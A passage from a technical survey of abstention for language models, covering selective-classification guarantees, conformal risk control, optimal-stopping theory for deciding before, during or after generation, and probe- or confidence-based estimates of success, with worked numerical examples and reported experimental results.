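If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all questions, a perfect ranking gives it an accuracy of 1 at any coverage $c$ up to $a$, and of $a/c$ beyond that. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. In the ten-question example it is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage and zero at 80%. They trace it to five sources:

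- Noise is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible classifier, because the input doesn't determine the answer.
- Approximation error arises when the model gets questions wrong that a better model would get right.
- Ranking error arises when the score places wrong answers above right ones.
- Sampling error comes from measuring the curve on a limited number of questions.
- The last source combines imperfect training with changes in the kind of input.

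Rabanser and Papernot present the sum of these terms as an upper limit on the gap, but with their formula for approximation error, the sum can be smaller than the gap. Suppose the right answer to each question is "yes" with 30% probability, and a classifier always says "yes". At 30% coverage the gap is 0.7, while the noise, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 0.3. Measuring approximation error as the shortfall from the best possible classifier makes the sum an upper limit again, but it counts some errors twice. In the ten-question example at 50% coverage, the one wrong answer would count as both a weakness of the model and a ranking error. The five sources are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as amounts to add up.

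Their experiments with language models used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the area between the curve and the ideal was 0.107 for the 4B version of Gemma 3 and 0.082 for the 12B version. For the 4B version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter they considered noisiest. They attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisy quarter probably also contains hard questions with definite answers.

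The ideal also relies on hindsight, since it ranks answers by whether they turned out to be right. If a model had the same 60% chance of success on each of ten questions, no score available in advance could rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

### From a threshold to a guarantee

A threshold that works on checked answers may do worse on new ones, especially if it was the best of many tried. In the ten-question example, the three most confident answers are all correct, but a model that is wrong 63% of the time would still get all three right in about 5% of cases. With 95% confidence, this result therefore rules out only error rates above 63%.

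Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that allows for this uncertainty. The operator chooses a limit on selective risk and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee will fail. The procedure sorts $m$ checked answers by confidence and tries about $k = \log_2 m$ thresholds. For each one, it counts the accepted answers $n$ and the errors among them $e$, then solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

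for $b$, the highest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. If $b$ is below the limit, the next threshold accepts more answers, and otherwise it accepts fewer. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ makes up for trying several thresholds. With 1,000 checked answers and $\delta$ = 5%, a threshold that accepts 200 answers without an error guarantees a selective risk of at most 2.6%. A single error among the 200 raises this to about 3.7%.

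They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a classifier that was 93.5% accurate. With about 5,000 checked images, an error limit of 1% and $\delta$ = 0.1%, the classifier answered 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

The guarantee requires the checked questions and the new ones to be independent draws from the same source. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, so a language model can compute it before the first token or from a finished answer. If the early score ranks questions less well, coverage will be lower, or no threshold will meet the limit.

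Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object to the search itself. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises, as it does between 70% and 80% coverage in the ten-question example, so a search that repeatedly halves the range may miss a threshold that satisfies the limit. The reported bound is still valid in that case, but it may exceed the operator's limit.

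### Guarantees for generated text

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting a different quantity: the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. This share can only fall as the threshold rises, because abstaining never adds an error. They use conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from $n$ checked examples. With $L_n(\lambda)$ as the share of those examples answered wrongly at threshold $\lambda$, it picks the lowest threshold for which

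$$\frac{n}{n+1} L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term counts the next question as an error. With 99 checked questions and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the model may get at most four of them wrong. The expected error rate on a new question is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of checked questions. The method requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the checked questions and the new one is equally likely.

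Limiting wrong answers to a fraction $\alpha$ of all questions can still allow a high error rate among the questions the model answers. At $\alpha$ = 5%, a model that answers only 10% of questions could get half of its answers wrong.

In their experiments, Google's Gemini Pro wrote one answer and ten further samples, then estimated how many of the samples agreed with the answer. This count was the score used to decide whether to abstain. One dataset asked when a person could have visited some place. With 3,200 checked questions and wrong answers limited to 10% of all questions, the model abstained on 12% of questions and got 8.2% of all questions wrong. When the score was the log-probability of the answer instead, the model abstained on 22% for almost the same error rate, 8.4%. Nearly 11% of the answers it gave were then wrong, which was still within the limit because the limit also counts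 the questions it abstained on. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

Free text also has to be graded before errors can be counted, and the guarantee covers only errors that the grader detects. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the longer responses by hand and found that a common measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them. Gemini Pro misjudged only four, but they had tuned its threshold on the same 100 responses. They conclude that the true error rate may be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) instead counts an answer as correct if the reference answer follows logically from it.

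Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that a guarantee should cover the answers a model gives, because users can see whether it has answered. They derive such a guarantee from Bayes' rule. For example, a model might get 60% of questions right if it answered all of them. If it answers only half, and that half includes 70% of the questions it would get right, then 84% of its answers are right. But their proof treats the model's accuracy on a sample of checked questions as its true accuracy. With 100 checked questions, that figure could easily be off by five percentage points.

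Another approach rewrites the limit on selective risk as a sum. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[(\text{error} - \alpha) \cdot \text{answered}] \le 0,$$

where "error" and "answered" are each 1 or 0. Every right answer lowers the total by $\alpha$ and every wrong one raises it by $1-\alpha$, so the total can move in either direction as coverage grows. Under a 25% limit, the ten-question example passes at 60% coverage, fails at 70% and passes again at 80%. A rule that takes the highest coverage that passes can therefore benefit from luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which an earlier rule of this kind exceeds its limit.

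*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) also requires all stricter thresholds to pass, which would stop the example at 60%. Its guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of checked answers grows. With the allowed error rate set at 15%, the models tested answered 46% of questions about conversations and got 14.3% of those answers wrong. On medical exam questions, they answered 59% and got 13.8% of those answers wrong.

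Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds for finite samples but requires a starting threshold already known to be safe. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%, there are 1,000 checked questions, and the starting threshold answers 40% of them with a selective risk of 5%. Their formula then allows the system to accept at most 20 more of the checked answers, raising coverage by about two percentage points.

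All of these guarantees apply to averages over questions. A model could keep its overall error rate within a 10% limit and still get 40% of its chemistry answers wrong, if it answered few chemistry questions.

### When the questions or the settings change

A guarantee no longer holds when new questions come from a different source than the questions used to check it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector to judge the open model Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions, and released only those whose estimated chance of being right exceeded 65% or 85%. On new questions from the same dataset, using the selector instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised coverage from 20% to 31% and lowered selective risk from 23% to 14.5%.

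Terven and colleagues then applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Averaged over the two thresholds, it scored worse than abstaining on every question, so for at least one threshold, the share of released answers that were correct was below the threshold. Part of the shortfall may come from grading, because they required an exact match with a reference answer and counted some correct answers as errors when the wording differed.

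Changing how the model runs can have a similar effect even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested a method that returns a set of options and guarantees that the set contains the right one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature and the quantization (the number of bits used to store each weight). Across eight small models answering hard multiple-choice questions, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched those used for calibration, and 63.9% when they didn't.

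One remedy they tested is to calibrate separately under every setting the operator might use and keep the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets of options larger. A system that either answers or abstains would instead abstain more often. For questions from a new source, the operator has to check a fresh sample of answers and set the threshold again.

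## The theory of deciding before, during or after writing

An operator can calibrate a threshold for a score computed at any stage of writing, so the guarantees of selective classification don't determine when to compute it. A later score can draw on more evidence, but the model must write more text first. Statisticians call this kind of problem optimal stopping. In the classic case, from the 1940s, Abraham Wald worked out how long to keep sampling before choosing between two hypotheses.

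### How the success probability moves

Let the success probability $p_t$ be the chance that the model's final answer will be correct, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of its response. At $t = 0$, the model has read the prompt and written nothing.

Suppose a model samples its replies and solves a certain problem on 55% of its attempts. Half of the attempts open with a good method and then have a 0.9 chance of success. The other half open with a poor one and have a 0.2 chance. So $p_0$ is 0.55, and midway $p_t$ is either 0.9 or 0.2, which also averages 0.55. This is true in general:

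$$p_0 = \mathbb{E}[p_t]$$

If the later values averaged more than 0.55, then the forecast of 0.55 was too low. A forecast should therefore equal the average of its later values, and mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, warns that people often misread the property as showing that waiting is worthless. Waiting doesn't raise the average, but it lets a system treat good and bad attempts differently.

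Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r = 0.5$. Answering blindly earns 0.55 on average. A system that checks midway finishes the good attempts and abandons the rest, which earns $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r, p_t)] \ge \max(r, p_0),$$

because a system that has learned something can always ignore it. The two sides are equal when nothing the system could learn would change its decision. If abstaining were worth only 0.1, for example, even the poor attempts would be worth finishing. The gain from waiting is largest when $r$ is 0.55, where the early decision is a toss-up.

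Checking the finished answer can work better still. An ideal check reveals whether the answer is right, so $p_t$ becomes 0 or 1.

| Policy | Average reward, ignoring the cost of writing |
|---|---|
| Abstain at once | 0.50 |
| Answer blindly | 0.55 |
| Check midway only | 0.70 |
| Check midway and at the end | 0.725 |
| Check at the end only | 0.775 |

Adding a midway check to the final one lowers the reward because it abandons the poor attempts, a fifth of which would have succeeded. If writing used no resources and the final check were perfect, there would be no reason to stop early.

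### If the question already fixes the answer

Greedy decoding seems to undermine this argument, because the prompt then fixes the reply and the true chance of success is 0 or 1 before the model starts writing. Writing adds computation but no information, so an observer who could simulate the model perfectly would learn nothing from watching it write.

But the only general way to simulate the model is to run it, which means writing the answer. Similarly, two ten-digit numbers determine their product, but one still has to multiply them to find it. A probe that reads the prompt's last hidden state has the results of the computation up to that point, and a probe 500 tokens later has the results of much more. A forecast of 0.55 from the first probe describes a group of questions that look alike at the start. Midway through the writing, some of them will look much better and others much worse,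 so the earlier example still applies, with questions in place of attempts.

The averaging rule applies only when the later forecast uses all the information the earlier one did. An estimator that reads only the latest token can lose some of that information, so its later forecasts can be worse than its earlier ones.

Shaikh's experiment shows both effects under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, wrote programs for 257 short tasks, and unit tests determined which were correct. A simple classifier predicted success from running averages of the entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token and the margin between the top two tokens. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. The entropy at individual tokens was higher in failing programs from about 5% of the way through, but between 25% and 55% the difference disappeared and briefly reversed.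 The running averages retained the earlier evidence, so the AUROC leveled off over that stretch instead of falling.

The classifier that scored 0.51 used only statistics of the output tokens. Other researchers have predicted success better than chance from the hidden states for the prompt, so the 0.51 doesn't show that the prompt contained no clue.

### What waiting costs

Now suppose that writing the opening subtracts $c$ from the reward. Checking midway then earns $0.70 - c$, which beats abstaining at once only if $c$ is below 0.20. At $c = 0.25$, checking midway earns 0.45, abstaining at once earns 0.50, and answering blindly earns at most 0.30, since it also requires the opening. Committing to abstain before writing can therefore earn more than waiting, but committing to answer can't if the midway check is error-free and subtracts nothing further, because the system has to write the opening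 either way and can still choose to answer after the check.

Whether a model should stop midway or finish and then check depends on the penalty for writing the rest of the text. For a poor attempt, finishing and applying a perfect check earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, minus that penalty. Stopping earns 0.5, so stopping is better if the penalty is more than 0.10.

In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty per token, $\lambda$, from a reward of 1 for a right answer. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses the same form. At the highest penalty in *OS-Pruner*, 0.0002 per token, the total penalty for an opening would reach 0.20 after 1,000 tokens. At 0.00001 per token, it would reach 0.20 after 20,000 tokens. Unless the penalty per token is high or the opening is long, the penalty alone rarely justifies abstaining immediately on a question like the one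 in the example.

The right decision also depends on how much information the system can expect to gain by writing. Suppose another question has the same $p_0$ of 0.55, but every attempt at it stays at 0.55 until the end, and the finished answer can't be checked. If abstaining gives a reward of 0.6 and writing the opening reduces the reward by 0.05, the system should abstain on this question at once. On the original question it should wait, which gives an expected reward of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.05 = 0.70$. No threshold on $p_0$ gives the right decision for both questions. Ehab and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that decide when to stop reasoning and give an answer. Even if the system has the exact probability that its current answer is right, the best fixed threshold can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal reward.

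Shaikh simulated the size of this effect in a setting where a small model, instead of abstaining, can hand a question to a stronger one. The small model succeeds on 60% of questions and writes 40 tokens at a cost of 0.002 each. The stronger model is right 90% of the time and costs 0.15, so a handover is worth a net 0.75. A shortsighted rule, which compares only handing over now with finishing the answer, handed over 62% of the questions at the first token and reached 93.4% accuracy at an average cost of 0.129. The optimal rule, which also accounts for the option of handing over later, reached 96.0% at a cost of 0.111.

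The optimal rule's threshold rose from 0.02 to 0.08 while the model was writing, then jumped to 0.75 at the last token. The penalty for one more token was so small that the model should give up early only if success was almost impossible. The simulated signal separated good attempts from bad within a few tokens, which favors waiting more than real signals probably would.

### The value-threshold rule

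*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest theory of dynamic abstention for language models. It adds one action, $\perp$, to the model's vocabulary. This action ends the reply and earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$ between 0 and 1, which represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person. A finished answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

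The value function $V(x, y_{1:t})$ is the reward to expect if the original model, which never abstains, finishes its reply to prompt $x$ from the tokens $y_{1:t}$. With these rewards it equals $p_t$. (The general theory also has a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is set to zero here.) Before every token, the system abstains if

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) < r_\perp$$

and otherwise the model writes the next token as usual. If the system abstains on a share $\alpha$ of attempts and a share $S$ of the answers it completes are right, its average reward is

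$$J = \alpha\, r_\perp + (1 - \alpha)\, S.$$

In the example with one midway check, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$. The objective has no per-token penalty. Stopping early saves text, but Davidov and colleagues measure that saving separately and don't use it in their proofs.

Assuming $V$ is known exactly, they prove that the dynamic rule never earns less than answering everything or abstaining on everything. It also never earns less than input-only abstention with the same threshold, because both rules apply the same test to the prompt and the dynamic rule stops later only when finishing would earn less on average. This supports letting the model reverse an early choice to answer, but it gives no reason to reconsider an early choice to abstain, which is final under both rules.

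The guarantee is weaker against a system that checks only once, at some later position $k$:

$$J_{\text{dynamic}} \ge J_k - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\tau < k\}\,(V_{k-1} - r_\perp)^+\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the position at which the dynamic rule stops, $V_{k-1}$ is the value just before token $k$, and the superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero. The subtracted recovery term accounts for attempts that the dynamic rule abandoned but that would have climbed back above the threshold by position $k$. If abstaining is worth 0.6 in the example, the dynamic rule abstains at the prompt because 0.55 is below 0.6, so it earns 0.60. A single check midway earns 0.75, and the difference of 0.15 equals the recovery term.

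The rule stops too early here for the same reason as Shaikh's shortsighted rule. $V$ is calculated as if the model will always finish, so it leaves out the value of being able to stop later. Davidov and colleagues derive the correct condition, which compares $r_\perp$ with the value of continuing with the option to abstain later. In their appendix, they argue that the threshold rule satisfies this condition, but they set the value after the next token to zero, as if the system had already abstained. In the example, continuing is worth 0.75, so the system should continue under the correct condition, but the rule makes it stop.

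The recovery term is zero if attempts that fall below the threshold can never rise above it again, for instance because the model never corrects an early arithmetic mistake. There is little evidence on how often real attempts recover. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested a system that accepts an intermediate answer and cancels the remaining reasoning. The system accepted 25 wrong answers, and continuing would have corrected only two of them. But it had rated those answers as good, and attempts that look bad may recover at a different rate.

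Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal among all policies that can abstain, provided that the original model earns the highest possible reward. When answers are either right or wrong, such a model succeeds whenever a correct reply exists. Their proof shows that its probability of success then stays the same throughout writing, so the rule abstains either before the first token or not at all. The theorem therefore covers only a case in which monitoring the text during writing doesn't help.

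Their last result limits how much the rule can gain over never abstaining:

$$J_{\text{dynamic}} - J_{\text{never}} \le \alpha_1 r_\perp + (\alpha - \alpha_1) L$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the share of questions declined at the prompt and $L$ is the most that one token can change the success probability. When the rule stops midway, it gains the difference between $r_\perp$ and the current value. One token earlier the value was still at or above $r_\perp$, so the gain can't exceed the latest drop. If a single token reveals the poor method and takes the probability from 0.55 to 0.2, stopping at $r_\perp = 0.5$ gains 0.3. If the probability never moves by more than 0.01 per token, the rule stops no lower than 0.49 and gains at most 0.01 each time.

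By the same reasoning, the rule can beat input-only abstention by at most $(\alpha - \alpha_1)L$. When the evidence builds up gradually, an exact version of the rule would therefore do hardly better than a decision made at the prompt. It would still avoid generating the rest of the text after each stop.

### Experiments with two small models

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Qwen solves 88% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and Phi-3 solves 87%. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, Qwen solves 43% and Phi-3 solves 16%.

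The researchers had each model write full solutions and labeled every token position by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained a small probe to predict that label from the final layer's hidden states. In theory, a flexible enough probe trained this way recovers the probability that the final answer will be correct. At test time the probe ran at every token, and the system stopped when the probe's estimate fell below a threshold chosen to give the desired abstention rate.

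They compared it with three methods that decide at only one position: a probe trained for that position, the model's own yes-or-no reply when asked whether it can answer correctly, and a fine-tuned version of the model with special tokens for abstaining. Each ran once before the first token and once at a later position, token 20 for GSM8K and token 100 for OlympiadBench. The table gives the share of released OlympiadBench answers that were correct when each system abstained on 90% of attempts.

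| Model | Answering everything | Best input-only method | Best at token 100 | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would release 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones under the dynamic rule, compared with 34 right and 66 wrong under the best input-only method. Qwen would release 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones under the dynamic rule, but about 340 of the attempts it abandoned, or 38%, would have succeeded.

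The dynamic rule also did best on GSM8K at every abstention rate. When it abstained on 70% of problems, the answers it released were right 97.5% of the time for Phi-3 and 99% for Qwen. The best checks at token 20 reached 87.1% and 88.5%, about the same as answering every problem. A probe trained on one benchmark beat the single-position methods on the other, so it had learned more than the features of one set of problems.

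The rule saved fewer tokens than the input-only probe because the model had to write some text before the rule could stop it. It saved 63–86% as many tokens as the probe when abstaining on 10% of attempts, and 92–95% as many when abstaining on 90%. At the 90% rate, it stopped the model, on average, within the first 15% of the full solution.

These results are good evidence that an early choice to answer should not be binding, at least for problems that the model works out step by step. They are weaker evidence for stopping midway, because Davidov and colleagues did not test a probe that judges only finished solutions. The dynamic rule checked every answer it released at each token up to the end, while the input-only methods used only the prompt. Part of the dynamic rule's advantage may therefore come from judging nearly complete solutions. For Phi-3, a single check at token 100 was no better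 than one at the prompt, which suggests that the useful evidence appeared later or at different points in different solutions.

### Noisy estimates and repeated checks

The case for a later exit assumed that the check is always right. If the midway check in the first example misjudges each attempt, good or poor, with probability $e$, a system that always follows it earns $0.70 - 0.35e$. Answering without the check is better once $e$ exceeds 43%.

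The probe in the experiments was well short of that point. When Davidov and colleagues added random noise to its estimates, as large as the typical spread between attempts, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 1–2%. Doubling the noise lowered it by 7–9%. Results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise, but abstaining still beat answering everything at every noise level they tried.

They chose the threshold to give the desired abstention rate, so only the ranking of attempts mattered. Calibration would matter if an operator set the threshold to the value of the fallback, and the probe's estimates were somewhat miscalibrated in all four combinations of model and benchmark. For the choice between stopping now and finishing, Shaikh shows that, at the threshold where the two are equally good, the average loss from using estimates is at most the penalty for an error times the average size of the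 estimation error. If the penalty is 1 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the loss is at most 0.05 per question.

Confident mistakes do the most harm because they keep the system from stopping when stopping matters most. Shaikh gave 30% of the failing attempts in his simulation the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over 37% of questions instead of 47%.

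The more often a model checks whether to stop, the more likely it is that noise will trigger a stop. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of valid steps, only 77% of derivations get through five valid steps without a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, only 37% of sound 1,000-token solutions would finish without one if the errors were independent. The real loss would be smaller because errors at neighboring tokens tend to occur together.

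The usual remedy is to control false alarms per response instead of per token. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of sound responses trigger any alarm. Davidov and colleagues do something similar when they rank attempts by the lowest estimate each one reaches. Per-response control keeps the false-alarm rate at its target however many checks there are, but makes the monitor less sensitive at each check. *TRACES* (2026), a method for cutting reasoning short, requires five low readings in a row, which filters out brief dips but delays every stop.

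A stricter approach limits the chance of *ever* stopping too soon. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) does this with a statistical test that remains valid no matter how often the system checks the result. The guarantee covers only stopping before the text contains enough information, so it doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

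### When the user is already reading

The only loss considered so far from abandoning an attempt is the text already written. But if an interface shows each token as it appears, the user may have read part of a wrong answer before the system stops.

Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, extend selective classification to this case. The classifier $f$ becomes the language model, and the selection function $g$ now runs at every token. It looks at the text before the next token and either shows that token or withholds it and ends the reply. The user is left with everything before the first rejection. For a reply $i$ that would have been $T_i$ tokens long, let $s_i$ be the number of tokens shown and $h_i$ the number of those that are hallucinated. Over $N$ replies,

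$$\text{token coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{T_i}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i h_i/T_i}{\sum_i s_i/T_i}.$$

Ordinary coverage is the share of replies shown in full. Suppose there are two ten-token replies. One appears in full without errors, and the other stops after six tokens, one of which is hallucinated. Ordinary coverage is 50%, token coverage is 80% and selective risk is $0.1/1.6$, or about 6%. The saving is the remaining 20% of the text.

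LEMON is a monitor that reads a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models at a time and tested it on a sixth. The models summarized articles, answered questions from supplied passages and described business records, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't support it. Averaged over models and tasks, the area under the risk–coverage curve (as a percentage, where lower is better) was 8.9 for the better version of LEMON and 12.3 for a monitor based on token probabilities. When Llama-2-13B answered questions, LEMON could cut the share of hallucinated content by more than 43% while still showing 90% of the text, but 27% of the replies then broke off before the end.

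Token coverage gives credit for these fragments whether or not they are useful. If a monitor stops the reply "The higher heating value of coal coke is 24.8" just before the number, the user sees most of the tokens, none of them false, but gets no answer. For short factual questions, almost all the risk is in the few tokens that state the answer, so the monitor has to act before they appear.

Standard scores such as AUROC don't show whether a monitor acts in time. De Negri and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule based only on the reply's length has a nearly perfect AUROC for this failure, but it can't give any warning because it fires at the last token. In one model, their probes had AUROCs above 0.96 at every layer compared, but the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before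 the loop as the worst layer did. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the typical first alarm came 137–232 tokens before the loop in two of the three models tested. In the third, it came after the loop had begun.

Showing text early can remove the benefit of stopping partway. In the first example, suppose that withdrawing a half-read answer does harm $s$. Abandoning a poor attempt then scores $0.5 - s$, and finishing it scores 0.2. If $s$ is above 0.3, the system does better to finish even the attempts that are likely to fail, so it has to decide from the prompt alone whether to answer. An operator can avoid this by holding the reply back until the checks are done, but this makes the response slower. If a reasoning model's trace is hidden, the system can stop anywhere in the trace without withdrawing anything the user has seen.

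## Predicting success from the question alone

A system that abstains before writing needs an estimate of $p_0$, the chance of success once the model has read the prompt. The model can state this estimate as a percentage, or a probe can compute it from the model's hidden states. In most comparisons, estimates made after the answer are better at ranking questions by how likely the model is to succeed, but the size of the gain depends on the task, the model and the method.

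### The chance for a question and the chance for an answer

Suppose a model answers the coke question ten times and writes 24.8 on four of them. Its chance of solving the question is then about 40%. But each of the ten answers is either right or wrong, and anyone able to check the answer "28.0" would give it almost no chance. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate the two quantities:

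$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the reasoning trace and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. The first quantity is $p_0$, and the second is $p_t$ at the end of the reply.

Predicting success from the question alone requires a different training label than judging a finished answer. For the question, the label is the share of sampled answers that are right, so all ten attempts at the coke question get 0.4. For an answer, the label is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their chance of being right as a percentage before thinking and again after answering. The reward for each prediction was 1 minus the squared distance from its label.

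Using the wrong label does more harm to the late estimate than to the early one. If an early estimate $p$ is trained on single answers, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - c)^2 \mid x] = (p - p_{\text{question}})^2 + p_{\text{question}}(1 - p_{\text{question}}).$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, so the best early estimate is still $p_{\text{question}}$, and the single answers just add noise. A late estimate trained on the question's success rate gets the same label for a right answer and a wrong one, so it isn't trained to distinguish them.

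Finlay and colleagues swapped the labels to test whether they mattered. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On TriviaQA, trivia questions unlike the mathematics used in training, the swap raised the error from 0.08 to 0.13 for the 7B model and from 0.11 to 0.26 for the 30B model. On mathematics, the 7B model did slightly better with the swapped labels. These scores are all for the late estimate, so the test doesn't show whether the swap made the early one worse.

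A question-only estimate gives every answer to a question the same score, which limits how well it can rank sampled answers. If a model solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a perfect forecast of $p_{\text{question}}$ has an AUROC of 0.90. With success rates of 70% and 30%, its AUROC is only 0.70. An early estimate can therefore have a low AUROC even when it is accurate, because the model may answer the same question correctly in one sample and incorrectly in another.

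### Ways to obtain an early estimate

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on a language model to predict P(IK) (short for "I know"), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled many answers to each question and trained the output to predict, from the question alone, what fraction were correct. They also studied P(True), an estimate of whether a particular answer is correct, for which they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the reply "True".

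Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, extended this kind of labeling to unfinished answers. They cut answers off partway, sampled several completions of each fragment, and labeled the fragment with the share of completions that were right. They then fine-tuned the model to state its confidence at any point, from the bare question to the finished answer.

A probe can make the estimate without changing the model. It usually reads the hidden state of the last prompt token, which draws on the whole question. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained such a probe on the open model Qwen3-8B to predict what share of eight sampled answers were right. They reused answers from the model's reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so they didn't have to generate more.

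Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn to predict whether a model's answers will disagree instead of whether they will be correct. To make the training labels, researchers sample several answers to each question, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. If ten answers to the coke question split four, three and three among 24.8, 28.0 and 25, the entropy is about 1.6 bits. The probe learns to predict from a hidden state whether the entropy will be high. Training it requires no answer key, but if the model gives the same wrong figure ten times, the entropy is zero and the probe learns to treat that question as safe.

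The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) told models to think briefly about how hard a problem was and how they might fail, without solving it, and then give a percentage. This requires no training or access to hidden states, so it also works with closed models.

### Stated confidence before and after answering

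Kale asked seven models to give their confidence as a percentage before they answered and again after they had seen their own answer. Averaged over the five open models, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on factual recall, from 0.55 to 0.59 on logic and from 0.59 to 0.62 on mathematics. Many of the gains for individual models were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Kale concludes that predicting success after answering, rather than before, helps most in mathematics. Almost all of that gain comes from one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79. The AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, and the open models gained least on mathematics. On logic, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

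*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports nearly identical figures for the two closed models but attributes the mathematics results to a different set of problems, so it can't count as a replication. The two papers also disagree on whether Claude's calibration error on logic falls after answering (from 0.34 to 0.27) or rises (from 0.34 to 0.47). Both report that waiting until after answering hardly changed either model's calibration on factual questions.

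Finlay and colleagues trained one version of each model to state its confidence before thinking and another to state it after answering, both on the question's success rate. On mathematics, the 7B model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 when stated before thinking and 0.79 when stated after answering. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.61 and 0.84.

This probably exaggerates the advantage of waiting, because the early versions were hard to train. The training method compares the rewards of several responses to the same question. Since the early label is the same for all of them, its reward varies little and is outweighed by the larger differences in the reward for right answers. The early 30B version had an AUROC of 0.51 on mathematics, about what it would get by stating nearly the same number for every question. Finlay and colleagues avoid this collapse in their own method by training the early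 estimate alone for the first 100 or 400 steps, but they don't report how well that estimate then ranks questions.

### Probes before and after answering

Probes usually predict success better than stated confidence does. For each of the five open models, Kale trained linear probes on about 1,000 questions per dataset. One probe used the hidden state after the request for an early percentage, and the other used the hidden state after the request for a late one. Before the models answered, the best probes beat the stated percentages by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the subject.

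Ni and colleagues compared their last-prompt-token probe with one that read the hidden states of the whole response. They scored both probes on the same responses to five mathematics benchmarks and five sets of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for both studies.

| Estimate | Task | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, five open models (Kale) | Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.66 |
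| | Logic | 0.55 | 0.59 |
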